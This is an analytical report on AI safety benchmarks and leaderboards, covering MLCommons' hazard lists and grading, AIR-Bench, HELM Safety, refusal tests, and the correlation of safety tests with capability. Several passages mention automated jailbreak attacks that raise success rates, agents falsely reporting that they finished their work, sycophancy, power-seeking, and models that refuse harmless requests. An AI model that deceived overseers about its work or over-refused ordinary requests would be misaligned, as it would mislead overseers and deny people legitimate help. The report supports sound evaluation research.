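MLCommons published version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a proof of concept, in April 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe how a small group of them drew up a list of 13 hazards over 10 weeks. The group took suggestions from the working group's weekly meetings, interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing lists. A hazard qualified if it was widely recognised as illegal, or if it posed a heightened risk to society or individuals.

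The group wrote prompts for only seven of the 13 hazards, citing feasibility. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 13 listed, 7 tested | 12, all tested |
| Elections | A separate hazard | Part of specialised advice |
| Simulated users | Typical, malicious and vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable only |
| Prompts in the graded test | 43,090, including 27,250 on hate | 12,000, with 1,000 per hazard |
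| Overall grade | The lowest hazard grade | A grade for all responses together |

The number of hazards fell because elections became part of specialised advice. Vidgen and colleagues had given election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. But in version 1.0, annotators judge electoral advice by whether it has a disclaimer, regardless of whether it seems true. They can therefore pass a false statement about voting hours that includes a disclaimer, and must fail a correct one that doesn't. The merger also moved elections into the contextual group, which organisations can leave out if it is irrelevant to their product.

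The overall grade changed too. Vidgen and colleagues used the lowest hazard grade because they didn't want to overstate a system's safety. Version 1.0 instead counts unsafe responses across all hazards and compares the result with a reference:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{\text{all responses}}, \qquad S^{*} = \frac{S}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference is the worse score of the two safest open models with under 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if $S^{*}$ is at most 0.5, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and "Poor" if it is 3 or more. "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

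Suppose the reference gives unsafe responses to 1% of the prompts for every hazard. Model A fails on 0.4% of the prompts for 11 hazards but on 5% of those for child sexual exploitation. Every hazard has the same number of prompts, so A's overall failure rate is the plain average, 0.78%, and its overall grade is Good. Model B fails on 1.6% of the prompts for every hazard, so its grade is Fair. Under the earlier rule, A's result on child sexual exploitation would make its overall grade Poor, while B's would still be Fair. Now a buyer has to check A's grades for individual hazards to find the problem.

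In their account of the grading system, Ghosh and colleagues don't explain why they dropped the lowest-grade rule. One possible reason is that prompts were now spread evenly across hazards, which made pooling more reasonable than in version 0.5, where 63% of the prompts were about hate. Another possible reason is measurement error. If each of 12 hazard grades had an independent 5% chance of coming out too low, 46% of systems would have at least one grade that was too low. A lowest-grade rule would often carry that error into the overall grade, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

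Later updates have added languages and attacks, but the list still has 12 hazards. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports the French release of 11 February 2025. In 2026 MLCommons lists tests in English, French and Chinese, and a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hazard list still does not include bias, although the working group was already studying how to measure gender stereotypes when version 1.0 came out.

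### Average scores and worst categories

AIR-Bench scores from November 2025 show the same kind of reversal among real models. The table lists scores for AIR-Bench's four broadest risk groups, taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

| Model | Average of four groups | Worst group | Rank by average | Rank by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
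| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 7 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 8 | 6 |

Qwen3 scored 0.61, 0.81, 0.86 and 0.88 on the four groups, and Gemini scored 0.64, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.83. Qwen3's average is 0.05 higher because it did better on three groups, but its worst score is 0.03 lower. Grok-4 moves from last place to sixth when models are ranked by their worst score instead of their average, though the bottom three models' worst scores are within 0.02 of one another.

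For seven of the eight models, the worst group was system and operational risks, which includes professional advice and automated decisions. Ranking models by their worst score would therefore mostly rank them on that group. Few people would consider unqualified legal advice more serious than help with weapons, so the worst score is not always the most important one. MLCommons reduced this problem in version 0.5 by comparing each hazard score with a reference rate for that hazard. Those rates ranged from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes.

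HELM Safety ranked six of these models in the same month, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The order was GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Llama 4, R1 and Grok-4, the same as on AIR-Bench. The gap between first and last was 0.14 on HELM Safety, compared with 0.53 on AIR-Bench. For these models, the choice between five existing tests and 314 regulatory risks affected the spread of scores but not the ranking. Both leaderboards depend heavily on refusals, which probably explains much of the agreement.

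### Scoring wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would score 100% on AIR-Bench and get an Excellent grade on AILuminate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal and that models can be too cautious, but their score does not penalize either.

MLCommons came closer to measuring wrongful refusals in version 0.5 of its safety benchmark than in version 1.0. Version 0.5 had 5,040 harmless prompts from a "typical user", which could have shown whether models refused too much, but Vidgen and colleagues said they lacked the resources to judge those refusals. Version 1.0 dropped the typical user and kept two types of user, both of whom seek hazardous responses.

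HELM Safety measures wrongful refusals with XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as how to "kill" a process in Docker, a software tool. RewardBench's Safety section uses some of the same prompts. The first six rows of the table below show HELM Safety's November 2025 results, multiplied by 100. The last row is an invented model that matches GPT-5 on BBQ but refuses every prompt in the other tests. It would score 44 on XSTest if 250 of the 450 prompts are harmless and each wrongful refusal scores zero.

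| Model | Average without XSTest | XSTest | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 97 | 98.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.3 | 96 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 99 | 91.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 | 97 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5 | 95 | 86.6 |
| Grok-4 | 80.5 | 97 | 83.8 |
| *Refuses everything sensitive (invented)* | *99.3* | *44* | *88.3* |

Adding XSTest moves the invented model from first place to fifth, below four models that answer ordinary questions. The order of the six real models doesn't change, because their XSTest scores differ by only four points. XSTest therefore discourages an extreme strategy but does little to separate the leading models. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* now marks the test as saturated.

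A combined XSTest score also doesn't distinguish between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Grok-4 came last overall but scored a point higher than Claude on XSTest. It may have refused fewer harmless requests or more of the harmful ones. A separate score for the harmless prompts would help a developer who wants to reduce unnecessary refusals.

### Which methods can improve a score

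Refusal training can improve all three scores, since most of the prompts ask for something harmful. Filters that block dangerous prompts or responses can too. MLCommons left them out of version 0.5 for simplicity. For version 1.0, it accessed some systems through interfaces where developers could add safeguards, so filters could improve those systems' scores.

A filter can raise a model's grade a lot without changing the model. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts and the reference gives them to 1%, so the model's grade is Fair. A filter that stops three quarters of the unsafe responses reduces the rate to 0.5%, which is Very Good. The higher grade may be fine for a buyer who receives the filter as part of the product, but it would mislead a researcher comparing ways to train models. MLCommons keeps the details of its automated evaluator secret so that nobody can use it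 as the filter.

Defences against attacks get less consistent credit. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original test applies 16 kinds of attack to its harmful requests, whereas HELM Safety sends the requests directly. Kaiyom and colleagues separately tested nine models with one automated attack that adds unreadable text to the request.

| Model | Direct requests | With the attack | Change in rank among nine |
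|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | stays 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 2nd to 4th |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 3rd to 6th |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 4th to 2nd |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 6th to 3rd |

A ranking based on direct requests would therefore undervalue whatever made GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B more resistant to attacks. Even a fixed set of attacks may understate how vulnerable models are. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tool from PRISM Eval that adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking. In early tests, it raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons' later jailbreak benchmark lets developers of jailbreak defences show progress.

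Research on deception by models would barely affect scores on any of these leaderboards. HELM Safety has a "deception" category, but it mostly concerns users who want to deceive other people, as with the phishing email. If a team trained an agent to stop falsely reporting that it had finished its work, or built a monitor to catch those reports, the agent's AILuminate grade would not improve, because each test is a single prompt and response, with no task to carry out and report on. Methods that help people oversee long or complicated work would not improve the grade either. Arena's Alignment Index does count false claims of completion, so the team could show its progress there.

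A model can also score well on hazard categories because it lacks ability. In an MLCommons pilot that combined images with text, some open models seemed safe because they had misunderstood the request. Improving such a model's general ability could lower its safety score, even though it was no more likely to comply with the harmful requests it understood.

### The case for fixed lists

Kaiyom and colleagues wanted a common list because developers were choosing their own safety tests. Researchers had published 102 safety datasets since 2018, but evaluations of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a later version of the review behind those figures, counts 144 datasets by the end of 2024. With so many available, a developer can report the tests its model does well on. HELM Safety gave 24 models the same five tests and published all the scores, including results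 the developers had never reported.

MLCommons argues more practically for a single grade that can help a non-specialist decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson compares this with the standard tests for cars and planes. Buyers and regulators would struggle to use a hazard list that changed with every new research concern, because grades from different years would mean different things. MLCommons therefore requires developers to name the benchmark version and to label results from old versions as obsolete.

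Fixed lists go out of date if nobody maintains them. Zeng and colleagues planned regular updates as laws and policies changed. But AIR-Bench and HELM Safety both run on Stanford's HELM software, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that the HELM leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026. Visitors can still compare older models, but developers can't use either leaderboard to show that a new method has improved a new model.

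### Have developers built for the lists?

The best evidence that the MLCommons taxonomy was adopted is a description of Llama Guard, Meta's filter for classifying responses. In its report on version 0.5, SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes MLCommons as saying the filter was "adapted to the specific MLCommons taxonomy". If Meta adapted it, the taxonomy shaped a product that other developers can use. However, Vidgen and colleagues describe Llama Guard as an existing filter with its own category names, and mention fine-tuning it only as a future possibility. The adaptation may have been little more than applying Meta's tool to MLCommons' prompts.

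The Future of Life Institute included both Stanford leaderboards as indicators in its safety index of AI companies, so a low score can affect a company's reputation beyond the leaderboard. That gives companies a motive to improve, but it doesn't show that any of them changed its training. A company's presence on AILuminate doesn't show this either, since MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first results because of public interest, and offered places to its sponsors.

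Developers may also have reason not to disclose that they trained for a hazard list. MLCommons says that hazard grades should help developers make targeted improvements, but it forbids them to study the topics in each hazard and tune a system to refuse those topics selectively. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. If a developer's poor self-harm grade improves, outsiders would struggle to tell from the grade alone whether it trained the model better, as the organisers want, or taught it to avoid the subject.

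With AIR-Bench, influence may run from companies to the leaderboard, because its organisers took many of the categories from companies' own policies. Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most categories that Anthropic's policy covers, but that policy predates the leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues noted that OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibitions in January 2024, and that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less than 10% of military requests. However, one of those versions dates from November 2023, before the policy changed. Refusals had also fallen across the categories in OpenAI's policies, from over 60% on average in older versions to under 40% in the newest, so the policy change alone doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

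## Sorting benchmarks into safety and capability

A safety test is useful for comparing alignment methods only if it measures something besides general ability. In 2024, a team led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found that scores on around half of the safety tests it examined closely tracked general ability, and proposed that safety research concentrate on properties that don't. Studies of newer models support the finding, but the proposal is hard to apply because the same test may or may not track general ability, depending on which models are sampled and how the test is scored.

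### One score for general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected results for 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Winogrande (common sense). They put the results in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the set of weights $w$ that spreads the models out most:

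$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(Bw), \qquad \text{capability scores} = Bw.$$

If there are only two tests and they agree fairly well, each gets a weight of 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both scores 1.41. With 12 tests, those that agree most with the others get more weight. The chat models' scores range from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model.

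This single score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, about what one would expect from the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability tests. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%. Because the score summarises how far these particular tests rise and fall together, a different set would give a somewhat different score.

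### Correlating safety tests with capability

The next step compares the order of the models on the capability score with their order on each safety test, scored so that higher means safer. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, the Spearman rank correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The table below uses five of the real capability scores with two invented safety tests.

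| Model | Capability score | Rank | Test A | Rank | Test B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 68 | 2 | 70 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 72 | 1 | 66 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 60 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 40 | 5 | 52 | 5 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 43 | 4 | 75 | 1 |

On test A, four models are one place away from their capability rank and the fifth matches it. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. On test B, four models are one place away and the smallest model is four places away. The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0.

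Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two US university entrance exams that test much the same thing. These are some of their clearest results for chat models.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
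| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that an LLM judge likes | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with an automated attack (GCG) | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
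| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, both discussed earlier, fall between these extremes, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.60. Ren and colleagues also estimated the training compute of 21 of the chat models. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those estimates, so training a larger model on more data would usually be enough to raise its TruthfulQA score.

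### The proposed rule for safety research

Suppose a developer applies a new alignment method to a model that is also larger than its predecessor, and the TruthfulQA score rises from 50 to 60. The extra size could explain the whole gain. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a capability gain as a safety advance. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind report on its Gemma models, which counted scores on the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety result. BBQ includes those questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias, and scores on them had a capability correlation of 0.77.

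Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing methods on the same base model, as the matched tests of DPO and classifiers did. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would survive once a test became popular. Early research on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would therefore rather build the control into the test.

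Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how this can work. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $p_c$ is how often the model is right at that confidence, the score for right or wrong answers splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big].$$

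Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. One that always assigns 80% and is right 90% of the time is miscalibrated, yet gets a better (lower) score of 0.10 because it is more accurate. On MMLU, the chat models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

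Ren and colleagues define safety research by goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They want researchers to report how strongly every new safety test correlates with capabilities, and to design tests with low correlations. They also think developers should claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved more than it would have from the general rise in capability alone.

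In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues also advise researchers to choose problems with low correlations with capability, then look for training methods that raise those correlations, so that later models improve on safety as they become more capable. CyberSecEval 2's test of refusing to help with cyberattacks had a correlation of −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models, which suggests that chat training had begun to raise it. A successful method would therefore move its test out of the group that most needs research.

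### Safety properties that improve with capability

A property can matter for safety even if scale improves it. People who rely on a model for medical facts need it to be truthful, whatever made it so. Ren and colleagues accept this in the conference version, where they say that such properties are still worth measuring, that scale may improve some without fully solving them, and that those cases justify more research. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, they limit the rule to tests that researchers try to optimise, which excludes "diagnostic" tests that check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability.

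These replies answer much of the objection, but they also mean that a high correlation alone doesn't justify ending work on a problem. A rank correlation doesn't measure how good the scores are. If five models scored 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55 in order of capability, the correlation would be 1, although even the best model failed nearly half the time and scale had barely helped. A reader of the post similarly argued that nobody could advertise much progress on a test whose scores hardly vary, and a co-author agreed that the paper could have stated this more explicitly.

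The rule is least convincing when applied to scalable oversight, which is research on supervising models whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues judged the field highly open to safetywashing because two datasets used in its experiments, GPQA and QuALITY, had capability correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. But those figures are based on models answering the questions by themselves. GPQA was meant to help researchers find ways for human experts to get truthful answers from a model that knows more than they do. An experiment on such a method could succeed or fail without any change in the model, and the correlation doesn't measure its outcome. The conference version of the paper uses GPQA as one of the 14 tests behind the capability score, not as a safety test.

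### Dependence on models and scoring

In the invented example, removing the smallest model changes test B's correlation from 0 to 1, because the other four models rank in the same order on both measures. As in the MLCommons pilot, a small model may look safe only because it lacks ability. Whether to include it is a judgement call, and here that choice determines whether B looks like a safety test or a capability test.

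Correlations from small samples of real models can be almost as unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. The share of harmless sessions that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models, but only 0.16 on 20. An apparent trade-off between this share and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, also disappeared as the correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

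Whether a benchmark counts as a safety or capability test can also depend on which score is used. On the same 20 models, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe sessions, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. By the 0.40 threshold, R-Judge would be a capability test with this score and a safety test with the other. However, a model can get full marks on that other score by calling every session harmless. TruthfulQA has a similar problem when models write their own answers. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 for truthfulness alone and 0.73 for a score that also requires answers to be informative. A model can do well on truthfulness alone by giving the useless reply "I have no comment" to every question.

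The two versions of *Safetywashing* also disagree on some results. The conference version covers 22 of the longer version's 26 chat models and reports a correlation of 0.29 for BBQ's ambiguous questions, while the longer version reports −0.37. Four extra models alone seem unlikely to cause such a large change, and the longer version gives the same figure for another bias test, so a copying error is possible. For MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures power-seeking, the correlation is 0.46 in one version and −0.46 in the other, probably because one of them reversed the scale. The conference version's conclusion that power-seeking decreases with scale depends on which sign is correct.

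Another reader of the post objected that newer models tend to have both more capability and more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the history of AI development more than the test itself. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by choosing more models with safety training. The co-author agreed that correlations depend on the chosen models and don't show causes, but defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which safety problems will persist. The co-author thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways, or even for a single model family. Limiting the comparison this way would make it fairer but leave far fewer models.

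A low correlation may also be noise. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The uncertainty here is larger, because eight of the 26 chat models are versions of Qwen 1.5. Noise in the safety test also lowers the observed correlation. If only a fifth of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between models, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as roughly 0.8 × √0.2, or 0.36, and the test would pass. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that a low correlation may come from flaws in a dataset, such as too few items to detect small changes. A test's developers could check for this by splitting its items in half and comparing how the two halves rank the models.

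### Results for newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 53 chat models, about half of them released after October 2024, on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on those tests. The main findings held for older and newer models.

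BBQ was one of the clearest cases. Models' accuracy on it tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model can get an ambiguous question wrong through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Part of a model's HELM Safety average, which includes BBQ, may therefore reflect how well the model reasons. Desai and colleagues also found that recent commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

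Refusal tests were an exception to the general pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found that the two kinds of test measure clearly different things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found the same trade-off on eight safety benchmarks. Across 134 models with complete results, a single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%, and the first two were almost unrelated. A leaderboard that averages tests of refusal and truthfulness therefore combines two separate properties, even if neither is general capability.

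Sorting tests into safety and capability may also overlook how they are scored, which may influence the results more. Desai and colleagues found that two tests tended to agree more if both used an LLM judge. Once they accounted for this, a shared subject such as refusal or reasoning no longer predicted agreement. A new safety test could have a low correlation with capability partly because an LLM judge scores it, while most capability tests have fixed answers.

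Other tests of unsafe behaviour fit the original pattern of low correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found only a weak correlation between this tendency and Chatbot Arena scores. Claude 4 Sonnet had a lower tendency than most of the models that ranked above it in the Arena. Under the proposed rule, this tendency would be a good target for safety research, since it doesn't seem to decrease just because models become more capable.

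### Leaderboards and the rule

CAIS now runs its own leaderboard, the AI Dashboard. It ranks models separately on text, vision and risk, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. The Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One of the six uses the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test.

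This layout prevents a strong coding or vision result from directly raising a model's safety rank, which is in the spirit of the paper. It isn't evidence that CAIS adopted the rule, because the newsletter presents the six tests as measures of hazardous behaviour, which is a reason to include them whatever their correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues credit earlier papers on RuLES, a test of following simple rules, and EQ-Bench with already reporting such correlations. CAIS runs the capability and risk tests on the same models, so it could calculate the correlation for each risk test and publish it beside the scores.

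## Effects on comparison, citation and funding across the cases

People responded to most of the leaderboard decisions in the eight cases, but mainly by changing what they reported, tagged or released. The cases include no documented example of a team switching alignment methods because of a category. Interviews suggest that language researchers feel pressure to compare their work with top models. There is much less evidence about funding, and it is mostly historical.

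### The eight cases compared

The last column rates the evidence that the decision changed what people compared, built or reported.

| Case | Decision | Revision | Recorded response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's model types | Sort reward models by type, with generative ones hidden at first | Generative models shown by default within about two months | Wu and colleagues drew candidates from only two types | Fair, for one study |
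| RewardBench's task sections | Give Prior Sets half weight | Prior Sets off by default, then dropped in RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues saw possible signs of developers optimising for the first benchmark | Weak |
| RewardBench's contamination flag | Flag models trained on Skywork's data | More models flagged | Skywork released a revised dataset | Good for the discovery of overlap, weak for the flag |
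| Open LLM Leaderboard's labels | Label models by training method | One chat label, and merges hidden | Uploaders changed their tags | Good for tags, none for training |
| AlpacaEval's score | Rank by raw win rate | Length-controlled score as default | The SimPO paper used the new score for its headline result | Good for reporting, weak for methods |
| Chatbot Arena's rules | Rank by votes and allow private testing | Style control and stricter entry rules | Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for voters | Good for votes, none for categories |
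| Safety leaderboards' hazards | Score models on fixed lists | A shorter MLCommons list and a new overall grade | MLCommons described Llama Guard as adapted to its list | Weak |
| Safety and capability tests | Favour safety tests that don't track capability | Allowances for problems that scale may not solve | Other researchers repeated the correlation analysis | Weak |

The best-documented responses took little effort. An uploader can add a tag in a minute, and a researcher who has already run AlpacaEval can report either score. Skywork did more work by retraining its models, but it kept the same method. Switching from DPO to another method can require new code, new data and months of work. Changes that take more effort also leave fewer public traces, because researchers rarely publish a note about a method they decided not to try. The lack of documented switches is therefore only modest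 evidence that none happened.

Model labels and task divisions seem to affect different people. A label doesn't change a model's score, but it changes which models appear beside it, so it mainly affects readers choosing what to compare. Wu and colleagues are the clearest example of such readers. Developers can respond to a label by retagging the model or complaining, as they did on the Open LLM Leaderboard, without changing how they train models.

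A task section or scoring rule changes the score, and developers can raise that score through training. Developers may have done this for RewardBench, and Meta tuned for Arena voters. Task divisions are therefore more likely than labels to change how models behave, while labels are more likely to affect which models appear together in a results table. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the Arena example concerns votes in general more than any one category.

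### What researchers say about leaderboards

The most direct evidence comes from *The Trust Paradox*, which is based on interviews with eight computer scientists. Three worked in natural language processing (NLP), two in human–computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another area. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. In systems and privacy, reviewers care more about theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs.

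Leaderboards had less influence on everyday choices of model. Seven of the eight people relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. But peers can pass on a leaderboard's rankings, so people who never look at one may still be choosing from its top ten models.

One NLP researcher looked for topics that leaderboards covered poorly instead of competing on saturated tests. A set of categories can also draw researchers towards topics it leaves out.

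The study's main conclusion is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them as rough guides. That is hard to reconcile with the five who barely knew of leaderboards. In the study's own count of themes, only three participants used leaderboards to narrow down their options.

The sample also limits what can be concluded from the interviews. Six participants were students and two were postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and personal referrals. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews, which relied on participants' accounts of what they did and did not measure effects on publications or funding. Even if the three NLP researchers had been a random sample, there would be a 5% chance of all three reporting pressure in a field where only 37% of researchers felt it. The interviews concerned the choice of models in general, so they provide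 little evidence about how researchers choose between alignment methods.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) supports the finding about reviewers with a larger set of interviews, conducted with 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Participants described better benchmark scores as the only results that reviewers accept without further justification. Some thought this rewarded small modelling tricks over understanding how models work. Others welcomed benchmarks because they had helped the field drop methods that were elegant but performed badly.

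The survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) found that 88% of respondents who took a side thought the field focused too much on benchmark performance. On average, respondents expected only 65% to agree. This underestimate could help the pressure persist, since researchers who doubt a benchmark may still optimise for it if they think their reviewers don't share the doubt. The survey predates all the leaderboards in the table, most of its respondents were academics, and many found it through Twitter.

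A more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew responses from 475 AI researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) reports that 75% of respondents thought a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. This finding is about evaluation in general, so it doesn't show whether leaderboards influence researchers' choice of method.

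Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped that people would use their benchmarks to compare models and guide progress, but were unsure whether anyone used them. Those in industry relied on internal methods for their own safety evaluations, such as deliberate attempts to provoke failures, records of real use and user feedback.

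This is evidence against strong steering, at least by little-known published safety benchmarks, because a category can hardly steer companies that never run the test. It doesn't apply as easily to RewardBench or Chatbot Arena, where developers visibly compete for places. The participants had worked on topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and five interviews can't show how common their experience is.

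### Citations and concentration

If researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks, the people who organise those benchmarks gain more potential influence. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with records from Papers With Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. They studied 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each. This is a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. If $x_i$ is the number of papers using dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of papers per dataset, the version corrected for small samples is

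$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}.$$

A value of 0 means papers use every dataset equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, used by 7, 1, 1 and 1 papers. The differences over all ordered pairs add up to 36, and the average number of papers per dataset is 2.5. The uncorrected value is therefore 36/80, or 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60. The median corrected value across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

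After controlling for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The change was smaller in NLP, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the choice of statistical model. The general trend towards fewer datasets may therefore not apply to language research, the field closest to the eight cases.

Part of this inequality comes from the datasets' ages. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of NLP datasets accounted for half of all use. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% accounted for half. Older datasets have had more time to accumulate users, so comparing datasets of all ages together exaggerates how strongly researchers prefer the most popular ones.

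Similar inequality appears in research on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware and sensors inspired by the brain. *LAND* (2026) puts the Gini coefficient for citations of that field's datasets at 0.65 in 2025, and notes that this is similar to the figure for scientific citations worldwide. Unequal citation is therefore weak evidence that any particular leaderboard has steered a field.

Research can concentrate on one benchmark without concentrating on one method. The SimPO paper, for example, compared nine training methods on AlpacaEval. To study how leaderboards steer method research, researchers would need to count the methods in papers as well as the datasets.

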